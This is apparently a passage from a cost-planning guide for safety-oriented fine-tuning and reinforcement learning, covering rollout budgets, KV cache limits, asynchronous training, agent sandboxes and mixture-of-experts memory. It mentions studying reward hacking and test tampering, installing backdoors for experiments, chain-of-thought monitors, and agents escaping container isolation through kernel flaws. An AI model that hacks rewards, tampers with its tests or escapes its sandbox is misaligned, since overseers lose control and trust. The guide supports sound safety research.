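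SimPO also has no explicit limit on how far the model drifts from its starting point. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they warn that a model could reach a low loss while its answers get worse. DPO can match SimPO's memory use, so saving memory is a poor reason to switch to SimPO.

### When the policy has to write its own answers

Reward hacking means a model earns a high reward without doing what the trainer wanted, for example by writing code that recognizes the tests instead of solving the problem. Researchers studying whether training causes this need a method that samples from the policy, such as PPO or GRPO, because the model has to try the exploit and be rewarded for it. Santacroce and colleagues saw this happen by accident when models trained with PPO on technical questions learned to repeat their answers.

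DPO can train a model to prefer exploits if the dataset contains them. This is useful for building a model with a known flaw, but it can't show whether the model would have found the exploit on its own. Iterative DPO partly addresses this, since the policy can find an exploit in one round and learn it in the next.

Sampling from the policy is a disadvantage when the policy rarely produces the desired behaviour. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) describes training models with 1.5B to 7B parameters to answer from a supplied text even when it contradicts what they learned earlier. DPO raised this behaviour almost to the maximum, while GRPO barely changed it because the starting models rarely produced such answers. A backdoor that the starting model never shows would pose the same problem, so supervised fine-tuning or DPO is the better way to install it.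 PPO or GRPO can then start from that model if the experiment is meant to test how reinforcement learning affects the backdoor.

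## Budgeting reinforcement learning with long reasoning outputs

Generating answers usually takes most of the time in PPO and GRPO, and its cost rises steeply when the model reasons at length before answering.

### One training step

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) divides reinforcement learning into three stages that repeat throughout the run: generation, assessment and training. Suppose a researcher trains the 8B model on mathematics problems with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. In one set-up from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each step uses 32 problems with 16 answers each, so the GPUs first generate 512 answers.

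A checking program then compares each final answer with the known solution and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. This takes almost no GPU memory but can be slow, for instance when the program has to run code against tests. DeepSeek therefore runs the checks while the GPUs are busy with other work. The software then computes each answer's advantage from the rewards.

For the update, the policy processes all 512 answers again, this time storing activations, and the optimizer adjusts the weights. The generating software needs the new weights before the next step. For an 8B model, full fine-tuning requires copying 16 GB, while LoRA at rank 32 requires copying only a 168 MB adapter.

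### Counting the tokens

The number of tokens a run generates is

$$\text{tokens} = \text{steps} \times \text{prompts per step} \times \text{samples per prompt} \times \text{average length}$$

Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 sampled answers each, or about 320,000 answers in total. The run could be divided into 100 steps of 100 problems each. At 2,000 tokens per answer, it generates 640 million tokens, and at 16,000 it generates 5.1 billion. The prompts add little, since DeepSeek's mathematics problems average 122 tokens.

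Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that training an 8B model for about 1,000 steps of 768 answers took 1,500 GPU-hours on GB200s, which use NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Answers were limited to 14,336 tokens. If they averaged half of that, each GPU-hour produced 3.7 million tokens, or about 1,000 a second. This rate covers the whole training loop, including the GPUs that did the updates. The table uses Together AI's B200 price of $9.29 for the GB200s.

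| Average length | Tokens | GB200-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 640 million | 174 | $1,620 |
| 16,000 | 5.1 billion | 1,395 | $12,960 |

An H100 is less than half as fast as these chips and costs less than half as much, so the dollar figures would be similar. The rule of 10 operations per parameter for each rollout token gives only 36 H100-hours, or $144, for the shorter run. The rate can also be worse than in the table. In the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, each step took about 13.5 GPU-hours instead of 1.5. That run used larger batches, but the paper describes the increase inconsistently, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to batch size.

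Output length matters most because it varies widely and is the hardest factor to control. The researcher sets the number of steps, prompts and samples, but output length depends on the model and may increase during training.

Some tokens also contribute nothing to training. If the model solves a problem 98% of the time, there is a 72% chance that all 16 answers are correct, in which case every advantage is zero. Khatri and colleagues got better results by leaving such problems out of the update and permanently dropping any problem once the model solved it in at least 90% of attempts. A cheap first step is to measure the starting model's success rate on each problem and remove those it nearly always or almost never solves.

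### How the KV cache limits generation

During generation, the GPU stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, so one token takes

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072\ \text{bytes}$$

The first 2 is for keys and values, and the last 2 is the number of bytes in a 16-bit number. One answer of 32,768 tokens therefore needs 4.3 GB, compared with 10.7 GB for a 70B Llama and 16.9 GB for the 405B model.

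Generation software usually leaves about a tenth of GPU memory free. On an H100, the other 72 GB hold 16 GB of weights and 56 GB of cache. The cache has room for 13 finished answers of 32,768 tokens, 26 of 16,000 tokens or 213 of 2,000 tokens. With a steady supply of new prompts, answers in progress are half finished on average, so about twice as many fit.

The number of answers in progress determines the speed, because the GPU reads all the weights from memory once to add a token to every answer, whether there is one answer or 400. It also reads each answer's cache. An H100 can read 3.35 TB a second, so reading the full 72 GB to add one token to every answer takes at least 21 milliseconds. The table shows the resulting upper limit on speed.

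| Final length | Answers in progress | Tokens per second, at most | H100-hours to generate 320,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 427 | 19,900 | 9 |
| 16,000 | 53 | 2,500 | 570 |
| 32,768 | 26 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

Making the answers eight times as long increases the minimum generation time 64-fold, because there are eight times as many tokens and the GPU produces them at an eighth of the speed. Actual runs take longer than these minimums. If generation reached a quarter of the maximum speed, the 2,000-token run would take 36 H100-hours for generation and about 29 for the reference model and the update, and would cost $260 in total. The 16,000-token run would take about 2,600 H100-hours and cost $10,300.

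This agrees fairly well with the measured rate for long answers but is only a sixth of the measured rate for short ones. The reason is probably that Khatri and colleagues spread 768 answers over 64 generating GPUs, or about 12 per GPU if only one batch was in progress. Using fewer GPUs with more answers on each takes longer but costs less. A test with the real prompts on one GPU would show which estimate is closer.

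The H200's larger memory helps with long answers. It has room for 25 finished answers of 32,768 tokens, and its maximum speed at that length is about 1.6 times that of an H100. It costs 1.5 times as much as an H100 at Together AI and 1.2 times as much at Nebius, so it is slightly better value for this work even when the model fits on an H100.

### Waiting for the slowest answer

The model generates each answer one token at a time, so adding GPUs does little to speed up a single long answer. At 50 tokens a second, an answer of 2,000 tokens takes 40 seconds and one of 32,768 takes 11 minutes. If the update needs the whole batch, GPUs that have finished their answers must wait for the longest one.

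*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on a family of open models, says its 32B reasoning model wrote 14,628 tokens per answer on average, with a limit of 32K. It calculates that giving each GPU a fixed batch and waiting for the whole batch to finish would have wasted up to 54% of the compute. Olmo 3's software instead starts a new prompt as soon as any answer finishes. This keeps the GPUs busy during generation, but a run that waits for every answer before updating the model still has idle GPUs at the end of each step.

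A lower limit on output length shortens the wait and reduces the token count. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model, in 3,800 A100-hours by starting with a limit of 8K tokens and raising it to 16K and then 24K. They estimated that replicating DeepSeek-R1's experiments would take at least 70,000 A100-hours, with a context of at least 32K tokens and about 8,000 steps. Some of the saving came from using fewer steps and starting from a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

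The cost rises quickly between stages. According to the model's Hugging Face page, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the run started with 8 GPUs and 1,024 answers per step, then moved to 32 GPUs and 2,048 answers per step. The first 1,040 steps and the next 480 produced about the same number of answers, but the maximum total number of tokens rose from 8.7 billion to 16.1 billion.

A low limit on output length can also affect the result. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better. They also found that their initial method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were reaching the limit. Their final method inserts a sentence telling the model that time is up, at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, so that it still gives an answer. The model doesn't write that sentence,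 which matters to researchers studying its reasoning.

### Sharing or separating the GPUs

A run can use all its GPUs to generate answers, then use the same GPUs to train on them. Each round of updates starts with fresh answers. HybridFlow, whose open-source version is verl, supports this layout, and *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) used verl this way to train a robot-control model on eight H200s.

The drawback is that the GPUs need memory for both training and generation. In full fine-tuning of the 8B model on eight H100s, each GPU holds 16 GB of sharded training state. During generation it also needs its own 16 GB copy of the weights, which leaves 40 GB for the cache instead of 56 GB. DeepSeek avoids holding everything at once by moving each model to CPU memory or disk when its stage ends, but the transfers take time.

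With separate groups of GPUs, each group can keep its software and models loaded. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of honesty in bargaining, used one node of four GH200s for training and another for generation. The safety experiments in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) generally used four GPUs: one to train the policy, one to generate answers, one to run a model that monitored the reasoning, and one to compute probabilities.

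When generation and training run on separate groups of GPUs, long answers usually require more GPUs for generation. Khatri and colleagues used 64 GPUs for generation and 16 for training. Olmo 3's 32B run used 20 nodes for generation and 8 for training, and generation was still the bottleneck. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, also found that generation took most of the time and energy.

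However, generation doesn't always take the longest. In *RoboHarness-RL*, collecting rollouts took 24 to 32% of each round, and training also took longer than generation in Ai2's 405B run. Timing both stages for a few steps beforehand helps in deciding how to divide a cluster.

### Training while generation continues

If separate GPU groups take turns generating answers and training on them, one group is always idle. Asynchronous training runs both stages at once, so a step takes about as long as the slower stage instead of the sum of the two. But the policy then learns from answers generated by a slightly older version of itself.

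AReaL and PipelineRL are both asynchronous. In the version of PipelineRL that Khatri and colleagues describe, the trainers send out new weights after every update, and the generators switch to them even mid-answer. The beginning of an answer may therefore come from older weights than the end, and the KV cache still contains keys and values from the older weights. A set limit stops the trainers from getting too far ahead of the generators.

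Khatri and colleagues compared PipelineRL with a common alternative, in which the generators produce a large batch and the trainers split it into several updates. Both reached a similar final score, but PipelineRL used much less compute because its GPUs spent less time idle. A maximum lag of eight updates worked best.

### Stale answers and mismatched probabilities

GRPO and similar methods correct for old answers by comparing two probabilities for each token:

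$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t)}$$

π_gen is the probability when the generator wrote token y_t, and π_train is its probability under the policy being updated. The update multiplies the advantage by this ratio, with a limit so that a few tokens can't dominate. The ratio starts at 1 when both models are identical and moves further away as the answers get older.

The correction is not enough when the lag is large. *GAC* (2026) reports substantially lower accuracy on reasoning benchmarks with a lag of 16 updates, and a complete collapse of ordinary GRPO with a lag of 32. Its method, which adjusts the gradients, came close to the accuracy of synchronous training. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead changes the weight given to stale answers, and also reports better results than ordinary GRPO. Neither method has been used long enough to be a safe default,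 so a small lag is the more cautious choice.

Longer answers tend to be staler. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model writes an answer from the lag while the finished answer waits for training, and finds that a larger lag slows early learning. If one arm of an experiment produces longer reasoning than the other, it may learn more slowly just because its answers are staler on average. Researchers can record the lag in both arms, or use synchronous training for the most important comparison. Synchronous runs are also easier to repeat, because in asynchronous runs machine timing affects which answers each update uses.

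The two probabilities can differ even without any lag, because generation and training software perform the same calculation in slightly different ways. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large MoE model, describes a run in which this mismatch stopped the reward from rising. Khatri and colleagues reduced the mismatch by computing the output scores in 32 bits during both generation and training. This raised their 8B model's predicted plateau in pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. The change made little difference once they had adopted their other improvements, but it still helped with a larger MoE model.

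With this fault, a model may fail to learn an exploit because the update used the wrong probabilities, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model resists reward hacking. Researchers can check for the fault by comparing the generator's and trainer's probabilities for the same answers before the first update. The ratios should all be very close to 1.

### Generating at lower precision

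Storing the generator's weights in 8 bits halves their size to 8 GB, but with long answers the cache takes up most of the memory. On an H100, 8-bit weights make room for 14 full-length answers instead of 13, while an 8-bit cache makes room for 26. Smaller weights help more with short answers, small batches or a model that barely fits.

Lower precision also increases the mismatch between generator and trainer if the trainer still uses 16 bits. QeRL, a method published in 2025, avoids much of this by using the same 4-bit base model for both, with LoRA adapters on top. The paper reports that generation is more than 1.5 times as fast and that a 32B model can be trained on one H100. It also reports that rounding errors made the model's outputs more varied, which helped it explore. That may help improve a score, but in a study of which behaviours a model discovers, it changes what is being measured.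 One comparison run at 16 bits would show whether this affects the results.

### What published runs cost

The table lists the published GPU-hours and any cost the developers gave. The last column uses Together AI's current on-demand prices. It applies the H100 price to the H800, a version of the H100 made for China, and the B200 price to the GB200. The last three runs are from 2026.

| Run | Model | GPUs | GPU-hours | Stated cost | Cost at current prices |
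|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 671B MoE | 512 H800s | 147,000 | $294,000 | $587,000 |
| *MiniMax-M1* | 456B MoE | 512 H800s | up to 258,000 | $530,000 | $1,030,000 |
| Longest run by Khatri and colleagues | 8B | GB200s | 100,000 | – | $929,000 |
| *Olmo 3* | 32B | 224 H100s | – | – | $21,500 per day |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5B | 8, then 32 A100s | 3,800 | $4,500 | – |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | MoE | H200s | 763 | – | $4,570 |
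| *RoboHarness-RL* | Robot-control model | 8 H200s | 415 | – | $2,490 |
| *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) | Qwen3-8B | 4 H200s | 288 | – | $1,730 |

The DeepSeek figure includes 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples, and 41,000 for R1. Another 5,000 were used to create supervised training data. The stated cost assumes $2 per GPU-hour, about half of today's H100 price.

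A model's size is a poor guide to these costs. At current prices, the longest run by Khatri and colleagues would cost over 500 times as much as the Qwen3-8B run, though it also used an 8B model. They were testing how far performance would rise with more compute, whereas most safety experiments can stop once the behaviour appears or after a planned number of steps.

Cost figures in comparisons may also be estimates. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reconstructed some costs from the hardware, the number of answers per step and step counts read off training curves. Among the runs with reported hours, it lists a 4B model that took about 1,536 H100-hours and a small project, Open-RS3, that took 96 hours on A40s, which are older, cheaper GPUs.

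### From one run to a whole project

The cost of the final run can be a small part of the total. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek's cost table omits the preparatory experiments it ran with a 30B model on A100s. A researcher who starts from an open-weight model doesn't pay for the base model but must still pay for pilot runs.

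The 100,000-GPU-hour run by Khatri and colleagues was part of a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They tested individual design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, then checked the combined method in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. For Olmo 3, generating synthetic data took another 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD's MI250X chips. Several training stages used this data, and the total also covers removing reinforcement learning prompts that the model already solved too often.

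The chain-of-thought monitorability study gives a small safety team a more useful cost benchmark. It includes over 240 reinforcement learning runs at about $100 each, with three seeds for every combination of model, task and reward. Those runs cost about $24,000 in total, and test and exploratory runs brought the project's estimated cost to $40,000–$50,000.

*Used Car Salesbots?* had an even larger gap between one run and the total. A single run took up to 192 GPU-hours, or about $770 at the H100 price. The whole project, including discarded debugging runs and comparison runs, used about 3,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $12,000 at the same price. Testing the trained models took about 200 more hours on cheaper GPUs, and calls to commercial models, including the judge that graded the negotiations, added roughly $2,000.

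## Budgeting reinforcement learning with tools and environments

When an agent is trained with reinforcement learning, each rollout has many turns. The model writes a command, a tool runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output before writing the next command. An agent that edits files and runs programs usually works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Sandboxes run on CPUs, so their cost is added to the cost of the GPUs.

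*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes how this works for coding tasks at Amazon. The agent receives a bug report and a sandbox built from a container image, which packages the code with the software it needs. When the agent stops, the training software copies the agent's changes into a second sandbox and runs tests there to calculate the reward. Agents can't share a sandbox because they would overwrite each other's files, so a GRPO step with 64 tasks and 8 attempts at each needs 512 sandboxes.

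The context grows with every turn. If each of 50 turns adds 200 tokens of model output and 400 tokens of tool output, the transcript ends at 30,000 tokens. All of them take up memory in training, although the model generated only a third. Recomputing the earlier context before every turn would mean processing another 735,000 tokens. Keeping the KV cache avoids this, but the 8B model's cache can occupy up to 3.9 GB per episode while the GPU waits for a tool.

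Episodes can also get longer during training. In *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the average episode grew from 18 turns to 25 as a 32B coding agent trained, so a budget based on the first few steps would have been too low.

### What the sandboxes cost

The cost of the sandboxes for one step is

$$n \times h \times (c\,p_c + m\,p_m)$$

where n is the number of sandboxes, h the hours each one runs, c its processors and m its memory in GiB. Together AI charged p_c = $0.0446 per processor-hour and p_m = $0.0149 per GiB-hour on 30 November 2026. With 512 sandboxes of 2 processors and 4 GiB running for half an hour, a step costs about $38, and 200 steps cost about $7,600.

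*DeepSWE* (2025), by Together AI and the Agentica team, trained Qwen3-32B for 200 steps with 512 sandboxes per step, which took six days on 64 H100s. Cao and colleagues put the total at 9,180 H100-hours, or $36,600 at the on-demand price, so the sandbox cost above would add about a fifth to the GPU bill. Smaller models reduce the GPU bill but not the number of sandboxes. If an 8B model needed a quarter of the GPU time, the GPUs would cost about $9,000, not much more than the sandboxes.

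Yan and colleagues estimate a much lower share for Amazon's runs, with sandboxes costing 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. They used a list price of about $20 per B200-hour, which reduces the sandboxes' share. At Together AI's prices for both GPUs and sandboxes, the share would be about 8%. The 122 runs trained a 35B MoE model with 3B active parameters. An average run used 175 B200-hours and 26,000 sandboxes, and its GPU time would cost $1,630 at Together AI.

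In sampled runs, Yan and colleagues found that sandboxes spent 74 to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model, so faster generation also lowers the sandbox bill. On average, the sandboxes used 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory they had reserved. Smaller sandboxes would save money, but average use is a poor guide to the size needed. In a check of 2,401 tasks, 22 ran out of memory at 8 GiB and passed at 16 GiB.

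Larger sandboxes and longer episodes quickly raise the cost. *MegaFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's system, which gives each task its own machine with 8 processors and 16 GB. Running 2,000 tasks of about 100 minutes each cost $1,005, or $0.50 per task, compared with $0.07 in the Together AI example. The same tasks cost $1,470 on 40 large shared machines.

A small team may be able to run its training environments on the CPUs in its GPU nodes. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes training a coding agent without containers on one node with eight B200s, 184 CPU cores and an 800 GB drive. This avoids a separate bill for sandboxes, but the agent's commands run on the same machine as the training software.

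### Storage, graders and other fees

The table lists estimated non-GPU costs for 200 steps of 512 rollouts. The prices are Together AI's, except for web search, whose price is assumed. Storage costs cover one month.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sandboxes | 2 processors, 4 GiB, 30 minutes each | $7,600 |
| Grading sandboxes | Same size, 5 minutes each | $1,270 |
| Container images | 25 TB | $3,700 |
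| Grading by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30,000 tokens read and 500 written per rollout | $980 |
| Grading by Kimi K3 | Same | $10,000 |
| Web search | 10 searches per rollout at $1 per 1,000 | $1,020 |
| Text logs | 30,000 tokens per rollout | $2 |
| Copies of the agent's files | 100 MB per rollout | $1,500 |

The choice of grader affects these costs most. A program that checks the agent's work costs almost nothing to run, while a strong model that reads every transcript can cost more than the sandboxes. Text logs cost so little to store that there is no reason to delete them, and a safety team will often want to reread old episodes. Copies of the agent's files cost much more, so they are worth keeping only for a sample of episodes.

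The 25 TB figure comes from Zhang and colleagues and covers the images for two common sets of coding tasks, SWE-bench and SWE-Gym. A project that uses a few hundred tasks needs far less. Network charges depend on the gigabytes downloaded and the provider's rate, so storing the images in the same cloud region as the sandboxes helps reduce them.

Downloading images also takes time. On Alibaba's large shared machines, starting a sandbox took 1 minute for a single task and 13 minutes with 1,000 tasks at once. Each machine ran up to 50 tasks over a 1-gigabit connection. If each task needed a different 1.3 GB image, the size of some SWE-bench images that Yan and colleagues used, the 50 downloads alone would take about 9 minutes.

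Caching the images on local drives avoids most of this delay. Yan and colleagues measured a median of 4.1 seconds to create a sandbox from a cached image and 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download it. For DeepSWE, Together AI preloaded the images on machines that each had about 200 CPU cores and 6 TB of local storage. The documentation for rLLM, the software used for that run, recommends the same kind of machine.

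### GPUs waiting for tools

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes delays before the first action, delays during each action and delays in the software that coordinates the rollouts. Start-up delays matter most for short episodes, because a long episode spreads them over many turns.

Cao and colleagues reduced the waiting by starting some sandboxes and grading finished episodes while the GPUs generated text for other episodes. On 16 H100s with 512 rollouts, this was 1.55 times as fast as a simpler schedule and kept GPU utilization at about 90% during generation. Their full run used 4,601 H100-hours, half as many as DeepSWE. Most of the saving came from training for 125 steps instead of 200, and the rest came from using 37 H100-hours per step instead of 46. They credit a better code-search tool for the faster learning.

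Even asynchronous training can leave many GPUs idle. In three of Amazon's four groups of runs, the half of the GPUs that updated the model spent 65 to 78% of each step waiting for finished episodes, so at least 32% of the rented GPU time in those runs went unused. Assigning more of the GPUs to generation might have reduced the waiting.

In the runs that Yan and colleagues traced, starting the agents' sandboxes took at most 0.9% of step time. Running the tests took 8 to 11% with one test suite and 38% in runs that used up to two. Keeping grading sandboxes ready cut the median wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, but it used 2.46 times as many processor-hours and did not clearly speed up training. Caching images is therefore a better first step than keeping idle sandboxes.

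A slow tool can be a much larger bottleneck. Cao and colleagues also trained a research agent that used a second model to summarize web pages. Each training iteration took 2,102 seconds when that model ran on a single H200, compared with 592 seconds through a commercial API. Training GPUs left idle by a slow summarizer can therefore cost more than the API.

### Failed environments

Sandbox failures tend to come in bursts. Yan and colleagues estimate that 91.2 to 99.7% of attempts to start an agent session avoided a sandbox failure in the first three groups of runs. In the fourth group, only 69.5% of attempts obtained a sandbox, but 12 of the 39 runs hit outages in the cluster's process for approving new sandboxes. In the other 27 runs, 99.7% of attempts obtained one. A budget should allow for an occasional lost day as well as a small steady loss.

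The extra engineering time is harder to estimate. Together AI's first setup for DeepSWE crashed under thousands of containers, so the team moved to Kubernetes, which spreads containers over many machines. Yan and colleagues list 41 operational problems, including an expired base image, a shortage of network addresses and commands that never returned, but they don't say how many hours the repairs took. At an assumed $100 an hour, one week of an engineer's time costs $4,000, more than half the sandbox bill in the example. If 64 H100s stay rented during the repair, they cost another $255 an hour.

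Some faults don't produce an error message. The version of Amazon's software used in the production runs could report a failed command as successful. An earlier file editor read only the first 2,000 lines of a file and saved the shortened version. In a test, 408 edits deleted 655,315 lines this way. In a safety experiment, a model using these tools might appear to lie about its results or sabotage code when the tool was at fault. Before training, researchers should run known commands and edits and compare the actual results with what the tools report.

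### How the remedies can bias a result

Time limits keep a few slow episodes from holding up a run, but they affect what the model learns. DeepSWE allowed 5 minutes for tests, compared with 30 in the official benchmark. It gave no reward if the time ran out, so a correct but slow solution counted as a failure.

Training runs differ in how they treat episodes that reach a limit. DeepSWE excluded episodes from the loss if they reached the maximum context, the maximum number of turns or 20 minutes of generation, so the model learned nothing from the longest episodes. As with truncated transcripts, an experiment with this rule could miss behaviour that appears late in an episode. Zhang and colleagues instead gave a penalty of −0.5 to agents that had not submitted after 100 turns. This may teach a model to claim it has finished when it hasn't, which would distort a study of honesty.

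Counting infrastructure errors as failures is worse, because it can penalize correct behaviour. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, but the sandbox for one of those 4 crashes before grading. If the software records a reward of 0, that attempt's advantage changes from 1.73 to −0.48, and training discourages every action in a correct solution. Amazon's software retries recognized infrastructure failures and, if that doesn't work, samples a new episode. This is better, but it still favours short episodes if long ones crash more often.

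Asynchronous training may also overrepresent short episodes in early updates, because they finish first. Researchers can check for these biases by recording episode lengths, timeouts, crashes and retries separately for each arm of an experiment.

Cached images can also cause problems if the agent and the grader use different versions. A version label can later point to a different image, so Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by identifying each image by a hash of its contents.

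Reusing a sandbox saves start-up time, but changes one agent makes can affect the next test. Yan and colleagues tested this by deliberately leaving altered files and settings behind. With ordinary cleanup, 64 of 787 gradings were wrong, while with a more thorough check, none were. A fresh sandbox for each grading is safer, especially if the model might learn to tamper with its tests.

Changes to the infrastructure may affect how well a model learns. In six pairs of runs, Yan and colleagues compared their original grading setup with one that removed faulty tasks, reused sandboxes and added access controls. Runs with the new setup scored an average of 2.3 percentage points lower on unseen tasks. Several things changed at once and the statistical evidence was borderline, so the cause is unclear. The result is still a good reason to use identical infrastructure in both arms of a safety experiment.

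Simulated tools avoid many of these costs. A script can return recorded outputs, or a second model can generate plausible ones. But the model being trained may behave differently if it detects that the outputs are fake, and a simulator can't reveal an exploit that its designers left out. Simulated tools are useful for testing the training code and for simple tasks, but a finding about hacking or sabotage needs at least some runs with real tools.

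Recorded data can be better than live tools for web search. Cao and colleagues found that their research agent sometimes retrieved benchmark answers from public websites, so they blocked several domains. A fixed collection of documents prevents most such leaks and keeps search results consistent across runs.

### Paying for isolation

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached real systems outside their test environments. A budget for agent training should therefore include the cost of isolation, particularly when an experiment rewards hacking or other harmful behaviour.

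Blocking network access adds little computing time. Amazon's network restrictions raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds, which would add about $6 to the cost of the 200-step example. But some tasks need the network. Among 500 known correct solutions, Yan and colleagues found 11 whose test results changed when they blocked outgoing traffic. If researchers don't find such tasks before training, the model will receive wrong rewards.

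Testing whether the restrictions work also takes staff time. In one check at Amazon, all six sandboxes labelled as having no internet access could still reach the internet, because the software that created them had not installed the block. In another, an unrelated container on the same cluster could run commands inside the sandboxes. Amazon has since added access controls, but its containers still share an operating-system kernel with other jobs, so a flaw in the kernel could let an agent escape.

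Virtual machines provide stronger separation because each has its own kernel. Together AI's sandboxes are virtual machines, and one with 2 processors and 4 GiB of memory costs $0.149 an hour. The same capacity on ordinary Amazon servers costs $0.099 an hour at the list price that Yan and colleagues used, if the servers are full. The difference is about $2,500 over 200 steps, which also pays for a managed service. This is a reasonable expense for an experiment that trains an agent to attack computer systems, but the sandboxes still need a tested network block and must not contain passwords or cloud credentials.

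## Fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models

An MoE model needs as much memory as a dense model with the same total number of parameters but far less computation, so a budget based on the dense model will be badly wrong.

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network of a dense model with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router, which is a matrix that gives each expert a score for the current token. Only the K experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs:

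$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j \in T}\exp(s_j)}$$

Here x is the layer's input for the token, T the set of K chosen experts, E_i(x) the output of expert i and s_i its score. Some models calculate the weights g_i slightly differently. Kimi K2, the model behind the trillion-parameter example, has 384 experts in each of 60 layers, and each of these layers uses 8 of them per token. Each also has a shared expert that processes every token.

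### Total and active parameters

Memory depends on total parameters because the next token can be routed to any expert, while computation per token depends only on active parameters. The table applies the usual memory and compute estimates to models listed in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*. These estimates exclude activation memory and assume 40% utilization.

| Model | Total / active parameters | Full fine-tuning | Frozen 16-bit weights | H100-hours per billion tokens |
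|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B / 3.6B | 336 GB | 42 GB | 15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B / 3B | 560 GB | 70 GB | 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B / 5B | 1.9 TB | 234 GB | 21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753B / 40B | 12 TB | 1.5 TB | 168 |
| Kimi K2.6 (the reference model) | 1T / 32B | 16 TB | 2 TB | 135 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T / 104B | 45 TB | 5.6 TB | 438 |

A dense 8B model takes 34 H100-hours per billion tokens, so gpt-oss-120b needs less arithmetic but almost 15 times as much memory.

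Full fine-tuning of the reference model needs 200 H100s just to hold the training state, while LoRA needs 25 to hold the frozen weights. With the 30% margin, full fine-tuning takes 33 nodes, or 264 GPUs. The computation for a billion tokens would take these GPUs half an hour and cost $540, but reserving them for Together AI's three-day minimum would cost about $70,000.

*Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (Jiang, 2026) gives a similar GPU count for reinforcement learning. It reports that training every parameter of Kimi K2 Thinking on contexts of about 4,000 tokens takes at least 288 A100s with 80 GB each. Of these, 256 train the model and 32 generate answers.

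Offloading also reduces the GPU memory needed to fine-tune mixture-of-experts models. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes full fine-tuning of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model at Applied Compute, a company that sells this service. The GPUs keep the 16-bit weights, while CPU memory holds the optimizer states and a gradient buffer, which together take 12 bytes per parameter. Updating the weights in chunks removes most of the buffer and reduces CPU memory use to about 8 bytes per parameter, or 22 TB in total. A full checkpoint takes 28 TB. Storing it would cost about $4,200 a month at Together AI's price, and writing it to a shared drive at 5 to 6 GB a second would take at least 75 minutes.

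Activation memory also grows with the number of experts per token, because each chosen expert produces its own intermediate results. Kimi K3 uses 16 experts per token. Feng and Bertoncini found that ordinary PyTorch code for one step inside the experts stored over 100 GB per GPU at about 100,000 tokens. Their version stores only the step's input and recomputes the rest, which saves about 90 GB.

### Expert parallelism and uneven load

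The sharding method used for large dense models works poorly on the reference model. Every GPU would need room for a layer's full weights, and the experts in one Kimi K2 layer take 34 GB at 16 bits. Fetching the next layer in advance would take another 34 GB. Network traffic depends on total parameters, while computation depends on active parameters. Even on fast links, each GPU would therefore need to process about 31,000 tokens per pass to keep the network from slowing it down, compared with about 1,000 for a dense model.

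In expert parallelism, each GPU permanently holds some of the experts, receives the tokens that the router assigns to them, and sends the results back, so the experts don't have to move between GPUs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 64 experts per layer spread over eight GPUs, so each GPU holds eight experts per layer.

The tokens then cross the network in every layer. In Kimi K2, each token's input to a layer is 7,168 numbers, or 14 KB at 16 bits. If all eight chosen experts are on other nodes, the exchanges for a 4,096-token example total about 113 GB over the forward and backward passes. A 50 GB/s link takes 2.3 seconds to carry this, while the arithmetic takes 2.0 seconds at 40% utilization. Software can overlap the two, as Instella-MoE's did during pretraining, but MoE training seldom reaches 40% utilization, so 20% is a safer figure for planning. At 20%,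 a billion tokens would take 270 H100-hours and cost about $1,080.

Small batches reduce utilization further because they leave each expert with few tokens. The average is

$$\text{tokens per expert} = \frac{\text{tokens in the batch} \times K}{\text{number of experts}}$$

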